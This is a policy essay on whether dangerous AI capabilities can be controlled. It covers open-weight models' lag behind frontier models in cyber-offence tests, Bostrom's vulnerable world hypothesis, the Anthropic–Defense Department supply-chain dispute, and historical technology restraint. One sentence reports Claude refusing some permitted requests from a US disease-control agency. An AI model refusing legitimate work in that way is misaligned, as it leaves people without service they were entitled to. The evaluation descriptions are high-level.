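A customer refused by one developer can also turn to another. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes.

Rival developers matter most when they publish their weights, because that gives the capability to everyone at once. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen quote an expert who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai said it would offer the most sensitive functions only to verified users.

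Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting registration requirements at OpenAI and Anthropic. The delay gave Z.ai's security partners two weeks with the model before everyone else. After that, Z.ai could verify only those who used the model on its own servers.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

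The time between a hosted model's release and the first open-weight model that matches it is a rough measure of how long refusing someone access keeps a capability from them. Epoch AI calculated this lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score higher than the model it is catching up to, not just close enough that the difference might be chance.

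An earlier Epoch AI analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, estimated the gap at three months, so these figures show no sign that open-weight models are catching up in general ability. The true gap may be larger. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models.

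For hacking, AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 did about as well on seventy short tasks as hosted models released four months earlier. It also attacked a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and got about as far as a model nearly seven months older.

More recent estimates point to the upper end of that range. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best hosted models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The Decoder reports a separate estimate of 5.7 months by Lyptus Research. The two groups use different tests, so their figures can't show whether the gap has started to widen again, but both put the lead at about half a year.

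The average gap between open-weight and leading models can hide a large jump by the leader. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos irrelevant. Test results for Kimi K3 gave a reason to doubt this the following month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study by UK AISI and its American counterpart, tested the model on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes. The most capable models, with their safeguards switched off for the test, achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

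The restrictions on Mythos had therefore gained at least three months, and probably more. But Kimi K3 also completed the 32-step attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts. The simulation has no active defenders and contains a deliberate way in, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can attack small, badly protected networks, of which there are many.

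An open-weight model at the frontier also needs more hardware than most people own, but they can rent the hardware instead of waiting for a smaller model that performs as well. An August 2025 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

### What it costs to catch up

The lag between developers doesn't apply directly to a small group that wants to train a model of its own. How long such a group has to wait depends on its budget and on how quickly training gets cheaper. Suppose that training a model with some dangerous capability costs *C* today, that this cost falls by a factor of *g* each year, and that the group can spend *B*. After *t* years the training costs *C* divided by *g* to the power *t*. The group can afford it once the cost has fallen to *B*, which happens when

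t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a capability that costs $100 million and a group that has $1 million, the cost has to fall a hundredfold.

Barnett cites estimates of *g* from 3 to 60. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, which is a factor of nearly 3 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, 2025), which puts models on a common scale, gives a figure close to the middle estimate, 6. The estimate of 60 comes from Barnett's colleague Aaron Scher and is by far the least certain of the three.

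| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 0.6 years |

In this example, the wait halves if the budget is ten times larger or if *g* is 9 instead of 3, a difference well within the range of disagreement.

Data from Epoch AI allow a rough check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 142 on Epoch's index after training that used an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 calculations. GLM-4.7, released that December, scored about 145 with an estimated 4.4 × 10^24. That is about 7.5 times less computation after ten months, or a reduction by a factor of about 11 a year. This comparison uses only one pair of models, and the figures are uncertain. Developers who follow the leader can also learn from its published methods, but a harmful group would be following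 too and could do the same.

All three estimates are about computation, but the formula is about money. The price of chips with a given performance also falls, which shortens the wait. Skilled staff don't get cheaper, and a criminal group may find it harder to hire them than to get chips.

These waits are irrelevant once somebody publishes or steals a suitable model, because the group then only has to run the model instead of training one. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If *C* is $46 and *B* is $1 million, the logarithm is negative, which means the group could have afforded the capability long ago.

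A harmful group will take whichever route to a powerful model is quickest. If training costs fall by a factor of 6 a year, a group with $1 million would wait 2.6 years to train its own model, but only six months if a well-funded developer published an equally capable one by then. The delay therefore depends mostly on which models a few rich companies publish and how well the others protect their model weights. Falling training costs limit the delay even if no company publishes its weights or lets them be stolen, because the group will eventually be able to afford to train the model itself.

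### What can people do with the delay?

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to permanently prevent a capability from spreading would require ever more intrusive controls as it became cheaper. She proposes accepting that it will spread and using the buffer to prepare. When a leading developer finds that its model can do something dangerous, everyone else learns roughly what is coming and can start building defences.

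This plan depends on the leaders reaching new capabilities first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why they usually do. When training becomes more efficient, more people can afford to reach a given level of capability (the access effect), but the companies with the most chips can use the same improvement to reach a higher level than before (the performance effect). So by the time a small group acquires a given capability, large companies and governments usually have a better one.

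Like the economic argument for faster science, this is reassuring only where a better model improves defence. A bank is safer if its AI finds flaws before an attacker's does, but a pathogen is no less deadly because someone else has a better model.

Giving defenders early access is the most direct way to use a buffer, and OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives this as the purpose of its programme. Anthropic's partners found 10,000 flaws, which suggests that early access can achieve a lot in a few months. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also describes a spike in the number of software flaws disclosed after Mythos appeared. Neither finding shows how many flaws attackers would otherwise have used, or how many the software's makers have fixed.

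Fixing a flaw can help attackers for a while, because the makers of open-source software often publish a repair before they send it to users, and a careful reader can see from the repair where the weakness was. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs in the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. A buffer that produces thousands of repairs will therefore protect people only if the repairs reach them quickly.

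Many organisations can't move that fast. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a dispute over whether open-weight models strengthen defenders. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, thinks they do, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. A critic named Papadatos replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Both are probably right about the organisations they have in mind. A software company with its own security staff gains a lot from a model it can run privately, but a hospital with old equipment needs to have it replaced, which takes longer than any lag researchers have measured.

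### Should society rely on resilience instead?

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should put resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, ahead of stopping the spread of AI. They doubt that anyone can enforce non-proliferation as the cost of training falls. They also think the attempt would make society more fragile, because when everyone depends on a few approved models, one flaw or breach affects everyone.

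They add that a model usually can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. An email that tricks an employee into revealing a password may look like any other business email, and a model that refused to write it would also have to refuse many legitimate requests. The signs of fraud appear later, in the sender's address, the link, and the number of people who receive the same message. Email filters and browsers can check for these signs however the text was written, so the checks also work against criminals who use open-weight models or no AI at all.

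This argument is persuasive for fraud and for much of cybersecurity, where people suffer many small attacks, learn from them and repair the damage. It is less persuasive when the first successful attack might be a catastrophe. In the COVID-19 pandemic, scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020 and the first vaccines reached the public that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but more than a million people had already died. A software company can send a repair to every user overnight, but people would have to make, ship and inject a vaccine while the disease was spreading.

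Some defences against pandemics fit Narayanan and Kapoor's approach, including DNA screening and the air filters that Buterin favours. But DNA providers still sell too much without checks, and fitting filters in most public buildings would take years. Until such defences exist, keeping the most dangerous biological help out of widely available models is valuable in a way that withholding help with phishing emails is not, even if the restriction lasts only a year or two.

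Denying people access to dangerous AI capabilities and building resilience against attacks compete for less money than the debate suggests. Developers pay for identity checks and filtered training data, whereas governments and building owners pay for ventilation to limit airborne disease. The two approaches do conflict over publishing model weights, because biologists and security teams may need an open-weight model to build defences, even if a government would prefer nobody to have it. Filtering training data might ease that conflict for biology, since a filtered model could stay open for most research, but not for hacking, where defenders need the same skills as attackers.

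## What does control cost, and who should hold it?

Control has four main drawbacks. People lose whatever good the restricted technology would have done. Finding violations may require watching people who have done nothing wrong. Whoever holds the controls gains power over everybody else. They can also use controls built for safety to get something unrelated to safety.

### Golden Rice and the benefits people never got

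In 2000 the plant scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had genetically modified rice to make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in places where poor families eat little besides rice. No country approved the modified crop, called Golden Rice, for commercial planting until the Philippines did in July 2021, and a Philippine court halted planting in April 2024.

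The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014) that India lost about 1.4 million years of life over roughly a decade because of the delay in introducing Golden Rice. They assumed the rice was available from the early 2000s and inferred that governments had held it back because of opposition to it.

Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in *Disembedding Grain* (2016) that the rice wasn't ready. The first version contained little beta-carotene. Scientists produced a much better one in 2005, but breeders still had to cross it into local varieties, and in 2014 the institute leading the work reported that its plants yielded less than those farmers already grew. Meanwhile, the Philippines had reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means, such as capsules and fortified food.

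Wesseler and Zilberman's figure is about 140,000 years of life lost for each year of delay. The loss due to regulators and opponents is 1.4 million years of life if they caused all ten years of delay, but 280,000 if they caused only two and breeding problems caused the other eight. The yearly benefit is also uncertain. In 2006 Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated that Golden Rice could remove from about a tenth to more than half of India's burden of disease from vitamin A deficiency, depending largely on how many people ate it and how much beta-carotene their bodies absorbed.

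The two causes of delay are also hard to separate, because regulation slowed the breeding. Potrykus complained that the cost of approval forced developers to commit to one genetic line early instead of trying many in the field. So the opponents probably caused some deaths, but nobody can say how many without estimating what breeders would have achieved under looser rules.

The calculation is a little easier for restricted AI models, because we can use rival models to estimate what would have happened without the restriction. If an open-weight model matches a restricted one after half a year, legitimate users lose about half a year of the restricted model's benefits, and defenders gain about half a year to prepare. If that delay is too short to help defenders, the loss to legitimate users is short-lived too.

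### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The drawback of control that worries Suleyman most is surveillance. Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis (2019) is the best-known attempt to work out how much surveillance safety might require. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which have mixed effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can't put a ball back, because they can't uninvent things, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one mostly by luck.

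His main example is a thought experiment about nuclear weapons. Building one takes rare material and a large organisation, but physicists didn't know this before they studied the atom. Suppose it had turned out that anybody could destroy a city with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Banning those materials would have been hopeless, and somebody would have used them to destroy a city.

The post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom* quotes the hypothesis that, if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably stop their citizens from committing serious crimes, no world authority can solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy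 civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Bostrom's name | How civilisation fails | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | A few individuals use a weapon that almost anyone can make | Policing that catches nearly every attempt, in every country |
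| Safe first strike | States gain by attacking before a rival does | A global authority able to keep the peace |
| Worse global warming | Millions of people each do a little damage that adds up | A global authority able to limit what everyone does |
| Surprising strangelets | An experiment has a catastrophic side effect that nobody foresaw | Worldwide caution about risky experiments |

He considers gentler remedies for easy nukes and finds them too weak. Governments could try to stop the invention, but the halt would have to cover every country. They could also try to change the motives of would-be attackers, but they would have to reach nearly all of them. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 million people could make the weapon and one in a million would use it each year, which makes 100 attacks a year. If better education, mental health care and ordinary police work prevented 99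 per cent of them, there would still be one attack a year.

Bostrom imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, to show what it might take to catch everyone who tries to build a weapon. Software interprets the recordings and alerts an officer if the wearer seems to be building one. People could still build weapons undetected in a country that refused the tags, so the policing also needs global governance.

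Bostrom doesn't claim that the world is vulnerable, and he accepts that such a system could keep a tyranny in power. A world with the tag would still be very close to the dystopia Suleyman fears. Because Suleyman rejects surveillance on that scale, his narrow path has to leave some chance of catastrophe, though he gives no figure for how much risk he would accept.

### Objections to Bostrom

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson writes that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases produces bad policy, as lawyers say it produces bad law. He is right to ask for the data, but even a flat trend wouldn't refute Bostrom, because past attacks are little guide to a weapon that nobody has invented. Bostrom's hypothesis also sets no date, so it is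 hard to see what evidence would refute it.

The policing might also fail to do its job. If one person in ten million is building a weapon, there are about 800 such people in the world. If the software wrongly flags one innocent person in ten thousand each year, officers must deal with 800,000 false alarms, or a thousand for every real plotter. Being questioned may turn some innocent people into plotters. And if a world authority abused the system, no outside power could make it stop.

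Mass surveillance has a mixed record at best. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls, and officials called the programme vital. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog with access to secret files, reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped after newspapers revealed the agency's surveillance in June 2013, apparently because some people became afraid to read them. Neither finding shows that surveillance never works, and a search for bomb-makers might do better than a search through phone records, but officials ran this programme for years and overrated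 it.

The resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor favour needs much less surveillance, but it offers little protection against easy nukes.

### Power over everyone else

Control over a technology usually leaves somebody in possession of it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had tested a weapon before 1967. They promised to pursue disarmament but still own the great majority of the world's warheads. India never joined, partly because it regarded this division as unjust. The treaty's benefits may well have justified the division, but the states that can't have nuclear weapons are aware of it, and some now support a treaty to ban the weapons altogether.

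Restricted AI models create a similar division on a smaller scale. Anthropic chose which organisations got early access to Mythos. A bank or hospital that it left out had to hope that one of those organisations would find and fix the flaws in its software.

A developer can also refuse a customer for purely commercial reasons. On 28 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date. Cursor makes a popular program for writing code with AI, and SpaceX, which now also develops the Grok models, had bought it. Anthropic had done much the same to Windsurf, another coding company, in June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy it. Windsurf said it got less than five days' notice, whereas Cursor got eleven weeks.

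A company is normally free to stop supplying a competitor, and Cursor's users can choose other models. But the power that lets OpenAI shut out a hacker also lets it cut off Cursor. Outsiders can't easily tell a safety decision from a business one, especially when a developer cites safety as its reason for denying access to someone it also wants to see fail. Competition law offers some protection, though American courts rarely force a company to deal with its rivals.

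### Anthropic against the Defense Department

In 2026 the U.S. government punished one of its suppliers, which wanted to keep some uses of its product off limits. Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was looser than its ordinary one and permitted offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

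In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin observed that these threats are inconsistent, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

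Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal notice arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, had told Amodei in an email about a revised contract, "I think we are very close here."

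The department argues that the government decides how the armed forces fight, within the law, and that a supplier can't have a veto. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told officials they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception, which no commander could rely on in battle. A model might also refuse an order by itself. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the government's disease-control agency, though the agency was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In a television interview on 20 November, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael complained that Anthropic's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development, which are much broader restrictions than the two limits in Lin's account.

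Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law wasn't written with AI in mind. It said it had never objected to particular military operations, and it offered to help the department move to another supplier.

Each side relied on a weak safeguard. A promise to use AI only lawfully means little where the law doesn't yet cover what AI can do, and the department can rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limits were contract terms, but the company couldn't see what the department did with Claude, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model that the department had already installed. Anthropic's refusal also didn't leave the department without AI, since OpenAI announced a deal with it at about the same time.

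### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the department had used two different laws. One designation relied on a law about sabotage by an "adversary". Lin blocked it in California in March and struck it down permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no hearing beforehand, and had exceeded its powers. By then the department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin refused the government's request for a short delay before the judgment took effect, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026).

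On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this second law covers manipulation by "any person", with or without hostile intent. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the issue was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and that Anthropic admitted building restrictions into Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" isn't the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

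The department can therefore remove Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. It can't enforce Hegseth's wider boycott, and other agencies may still buy from Anthropic. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed this on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) judged a rehearing likely, because the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

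The appeals ruling matters to any developer that builds limits into a model. A limit that Anthropic trains into Claude works even when nobody is watching, so it is a better control than a contract term. But the majority counted that as a supply chain risk. In its petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic warns that a law aimed at hostile foreigners could now cover every government contractor.

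The department was always free to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed that. A ban on using Claude in contractors' military work is also defensible, because that work can end up in a weapon. The ban on all other business with Anthropic is much harder to justify as a safety measure. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's own lawyers backed away from it, telling Lin's court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work.

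Neither a company nor a defence secretary is a good permanent choice to decide which uses are allowed. A company can change its terms under commercial pressure, and a secretary has an interest in facing as few limits as possible. Congress could forbid or permit these uses by law for every supplier at once. Until it does, the rules will depend on which side has more bargaining power.

### What would make control legitimate?

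People are more likely to accept a restriction, even one that hurts them, if the rules were public beforehand, they can answer the case against them and appeal, someone independent checks the evidence, and the restriction expires unless renewed. Perez wants some of these protections for emergency orders, and Anthropic asked for a transparent legal process after the Fable 5 suspension. In the Santa Clara Principles of 2018, civil-liberties groups and academics asked social media companies to publish figures on the posts they remove and the accounts they suspend, and to give affected users notice and a right of appeal. EU law now requires something similar of large platforms, but legislators had social media and online marketplaces in mind, not developers who turn away a customer.

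Existing regimes meet these conditions only in part.

| Regime | Public rules | Chance to answer or appeal | Independent review | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Yes | Members can explain a breach to a committee | Expert panels report at least every four years | No, but members can revise the limits |
| American collection of phone records | The law was public, but its interpretation was secret until 2013 | None for the people whose records it covered | A secret court, and later the oversight board | Yes: the power lapsed in 2020 |
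| Export order on Fable 5 | No specific finding published | Talks with officials | None before officials lifted it | Officials lifted it when they chose |
| Designation of Anthropic | The laws were public, but the full reasons came out only in court | Only after it took effect | Two courts, which disagreed | No: permanent |

The safeguards in these laws didn't help Anthropic much. Before designating a company under the law in Lin's case, the secretary must consult officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Lin found nothing in the record about which milder measures the department had considered. The law in the Washington case also requires notice and a chance to respond. The majority there accepted that the department had skipped this step, but called the error harmless because a response wouldn't have changed the secretary's decision.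 On that reasoning, the right to respond protects a company least when it most needs protection, against an official who has already made up his mind.

Anthropic would have had even less legal recourse against the Fable 5 order, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review on the theory that judges shouldn't second-guess foreign policy. The exemption makes more sense for a shipment of missile parts than for a product that officials want to take away from the public.

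The phone-records programme came closest to having all the protections, and they eventually worked. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, after the oversight board had reported, and let the underlying power expire in 2020. But this happened only because Edward Snowden, a contractor's employee, had leaked the secret interpretation of the law. The board also proved fragile. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, which left it without enough members to act.

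Independent review takes time, and an official who believes a model is helping attackers can't wait for a hearing. The usual compromise is to let the official act first and have someone review the decision soon afterwards. For AI, that review would have to come very quickly. Lin's first ruling came 27 days after Trump's order, which is fast for a court, but the Fable 5 suspension lasted only 18 days. For orders that short, an automatic expiry after a few days protects a company better than a right to sue, because officials then have to produce their evidence to extend the order.

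## Does history show that technologies can be held back?

Arguments about who should control a technology assume that somebody can control it. But in an interview for Roland Berger's *AI and society*, Suleyman said that people had never managed to contain technology, and gave examples as different as stone tools and electricity. Other researchers have collected long lists of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built. Most of the examples on both sides are real, so whether AI can be held back depends largely on which of them it resembles.

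### The case that they can't

Suleyman says foundational technologies spread by a seemingly immutable law, citing the internal combustion engine. In the 1870s only a few worked, all in German workshops. Carl Benz built the first practical car in 1885 but had sold only 69 cars eight years later. Just over a century after that, the world had more than two billion engines. Suleyman considers nuclear weapons only a "very partial and uneasy exception", because thousands of warheads remain and more states want them.

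The trouble with this law is that a technology only counts as "foundational" once many people have built on it, so a technology stopped early can never appear on the list.

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) offers a more careful version, the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if scientific and technological development doesn't effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that possible technology could provide. A government can refuse to fund a line of research, but instruments and knowledge keep improving in other fields. Eventually someone reaches the same capability by another route, or the neglected route becomes so easy that it takes very little effort.

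Bostrom points out that his conjecture could be false, because some capability might be too difficult to obtain even with endless effort, or people might never develop one that they could have. The conjecture also sets no date by which a capability will be obtained, and he adds that people who obtain one may never use it. It is therefore an argument against permanent ignorance of a capability, and is consistent with a delay of two centuries or a permanent ban on a particular use.

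Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, make an economic argument that applies to the next few decades. They ask whether AI that can replace most human workers would make the world economy grow by 30 per cent a year or more, and whether regulation could prevent that. They think the gains would be too large for governments to resist. In one of their models, the work that AI can't do holds back the rest. If a share *f* of tasks resists automation, total output rises by a factor of

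f^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is a negative number that measures how badly the tasks hold one another back. If a tenth of tasks resist automation and ρ is −1, output rises a hundredfold. This assumes an unlimited supply of AI labour for the other tasks, which they admit is too generous. If AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. But they know of no recent innovation that offers anything close to that.

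Like Barnett, they also expect falling computation needs to undermine limits on training, citing estimates that the computation needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months. They think governments could enforce limits on training runs above roughly 10^27 calculations for some time, but would eventually need ever more surveillance to do it.

England tried to keep the Industrial Revolution at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery. People smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to the United States in 1789. By the end of 1790 he had spinning machines running in Rhode Island.

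Erdil and Besiroglu find no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay such changes. They conclude that regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth from AI, but they don't rule it out. They concede that the record is sparse, because hardly any earlier technology could have raised output tenfold. The English bans are also a weak test because the machines already existed, and any mechanic who had worked on them could take the knowledge abroad.

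### The case that they can

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists more than twenty technologies that were delayed or abandoned, from nuclear-powered aircraft to an early Soviet internet. He thinks people underestimate how often this happens because they remember the weapons that exist and the treaties that failed, but rarely hear about proposals that nobody built. Some cases left no public record.

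Hindsight also distorts the cases people remember. When a state gives up a promising technology, later observers tend to assume it could never have worked and that the state would otherwise have raced to build it. Maas accepts that this is sometimes true, but finds that in a few cases governments stopped because of genuine worries about risk, treaty commitments, their international standing or public pressure.

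He is right that the record is biased, but correcting for the missing cases could make restraint look either more or less common. The forgotten proposals must also include many bad ideas that people dropped without needing any restraint.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, looks for a narrower class of cases, which it calls "resisted technological temptations". These are technologies that people largely left alone even though somebody had a strong incentive to pursue them. Jeffrey Heninger, who researched them for the group, includes nuclear power in the United States, schemes to cool the climate, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He argues that regulation can stop progress in one industry while the rest of society carries on, without the global police state that some people think a long halt to AI would require.

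### Guns in Japan

Maas lists a 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603. Portuguese traders had brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon made them in large numbers. Gunners helped win the battle of Nagashino in 1575. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) popularised the story that the Japanese then deliberately returned to the sword.

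The shoguns licensed and restricted gunmaking but didn't abolish guns. Farmers kept many of them to protect their crops from wild boar, and regional lords kept others in their armouries. Guns for war nearly stopped improving because Japan saw hardly any war after 1638. The government had defeated its rivals at home and admitted few foreigners.

That ended after American warships arrived in 1853 and demanded that Japan open its ports. Within a few years Japanese leaders were buying modern rifles and cannon. Japan had managed without better guns for more than two centuries, but only while nobody was in a position to attack it with them.

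### The nuclear-powered missile

In 1957 American engineers began Project Pluto to build a cruise missile powered by a nuclear reactor. The missile would have flown low at about three times the speed of sound, with almost unlimited range, and dropped hydrogen bombs along its route. In May 1964 the engineers successfully ran a full-scale engine on the ground in Nevada for about five minutes, but the government cancelled the project that July.

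It had several reasons. Ballistic missiles could reach the Soviet Union faster and were harder to shoot down. The unshielded reactor would have exposed people under the flight path, including those in allied countries, to radiation, and nobody had found a safe place to test it in flight. Some officials also feared that the Soviet Union would build a similar weapon in response.

In 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik. In October 2025 Russia said that it had flown one for about 14,000 kilometres. American missile defences, which Putin said the missile could evade, had given Russia a motive that the United States had lacked in 1964. The idea had gone unused for about sixty years, until another state wanted it enough. This fits Bostrom's conjecture fairly well, although the weapon also did no damage in those sixty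 years.

### Nuclear power in the United States

Heninger's main case is nuclear power, which worked and had obvious economic value. He says that regulators kept adding requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense, and that the United States built none between 1978 and 2023. The economy grew anyway, though he thinks someone told in 1978 about the coming halt might have expected a war or an economic collapse.

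This overstates the halt in American reactor construction, because dozens of reactors already being built opened after 1978, and nuclear plants still supply almost a fifth of the country's electricity. But companies started almost no new ones. The first reactor both started and finished after 1978, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023, about seven years late.

Regulation was only one cause of the halt in the United States. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil crisis of 1973, and interest rates rose. Utilities had already cancelled many reactor orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. The halt didn't extend to France, which kept building through the 1980s and came to get about three quarters of its electricity from reactors.

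Americans also had a good substitute for nuclear power, since they could get the same electricity from coal and gas plants. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to be more like nuclear weapons, which governments control imperfectly, than like nuclear power, because a country would give up much more by refusing AI than by refusing nuclear power. Heninger replies that politicians don't know what AI will be worth. They know only that its promoters promise great wealth, as promoters of other technologies have done. His reply gets weaker once a technology starts to earn money, because officials can then see some of the gains for themselves.

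### What the lists can prove

A fair test would take technologies that people wanted and could have built, and count how many were held back. Suleyman starts with technologies that spread and Maas with ones that didn't, so neither can show how often restraint succeeds. About thirty states considered acquiring nuclear weapons and ten of them did, which is the closest thing to such a count.

Some of Maas's examples aren't cases of restraint. The table gives his explanation for six of his examples, followed by a separate judgement of whether each counts as restraint.

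| Case | Maas's explanation | Did people hold back something wanted and workable? |
|---|---|---|
| Flying shuttle for weaving, invented in 1733 | Nobody had noticed the possibility in five thousand years | No: nobody made a decision |
| Mechanised sawmills in England | People wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them | Yes, by mistake: such mills worked well in the Netherlands |
| Electric cars in the United States after the 1900s | Buyers thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring | Doubtful: batteries also limited their range |
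| Weather control in the Vietnam War | Treaties ended it | Partly: the cloud seeding stopped in 1972, five years before the treaty |
| Half a billion copper needles in orbit, to relay radio signals | The United States abandoned the project | Doubtful: communications satellites did the job better |
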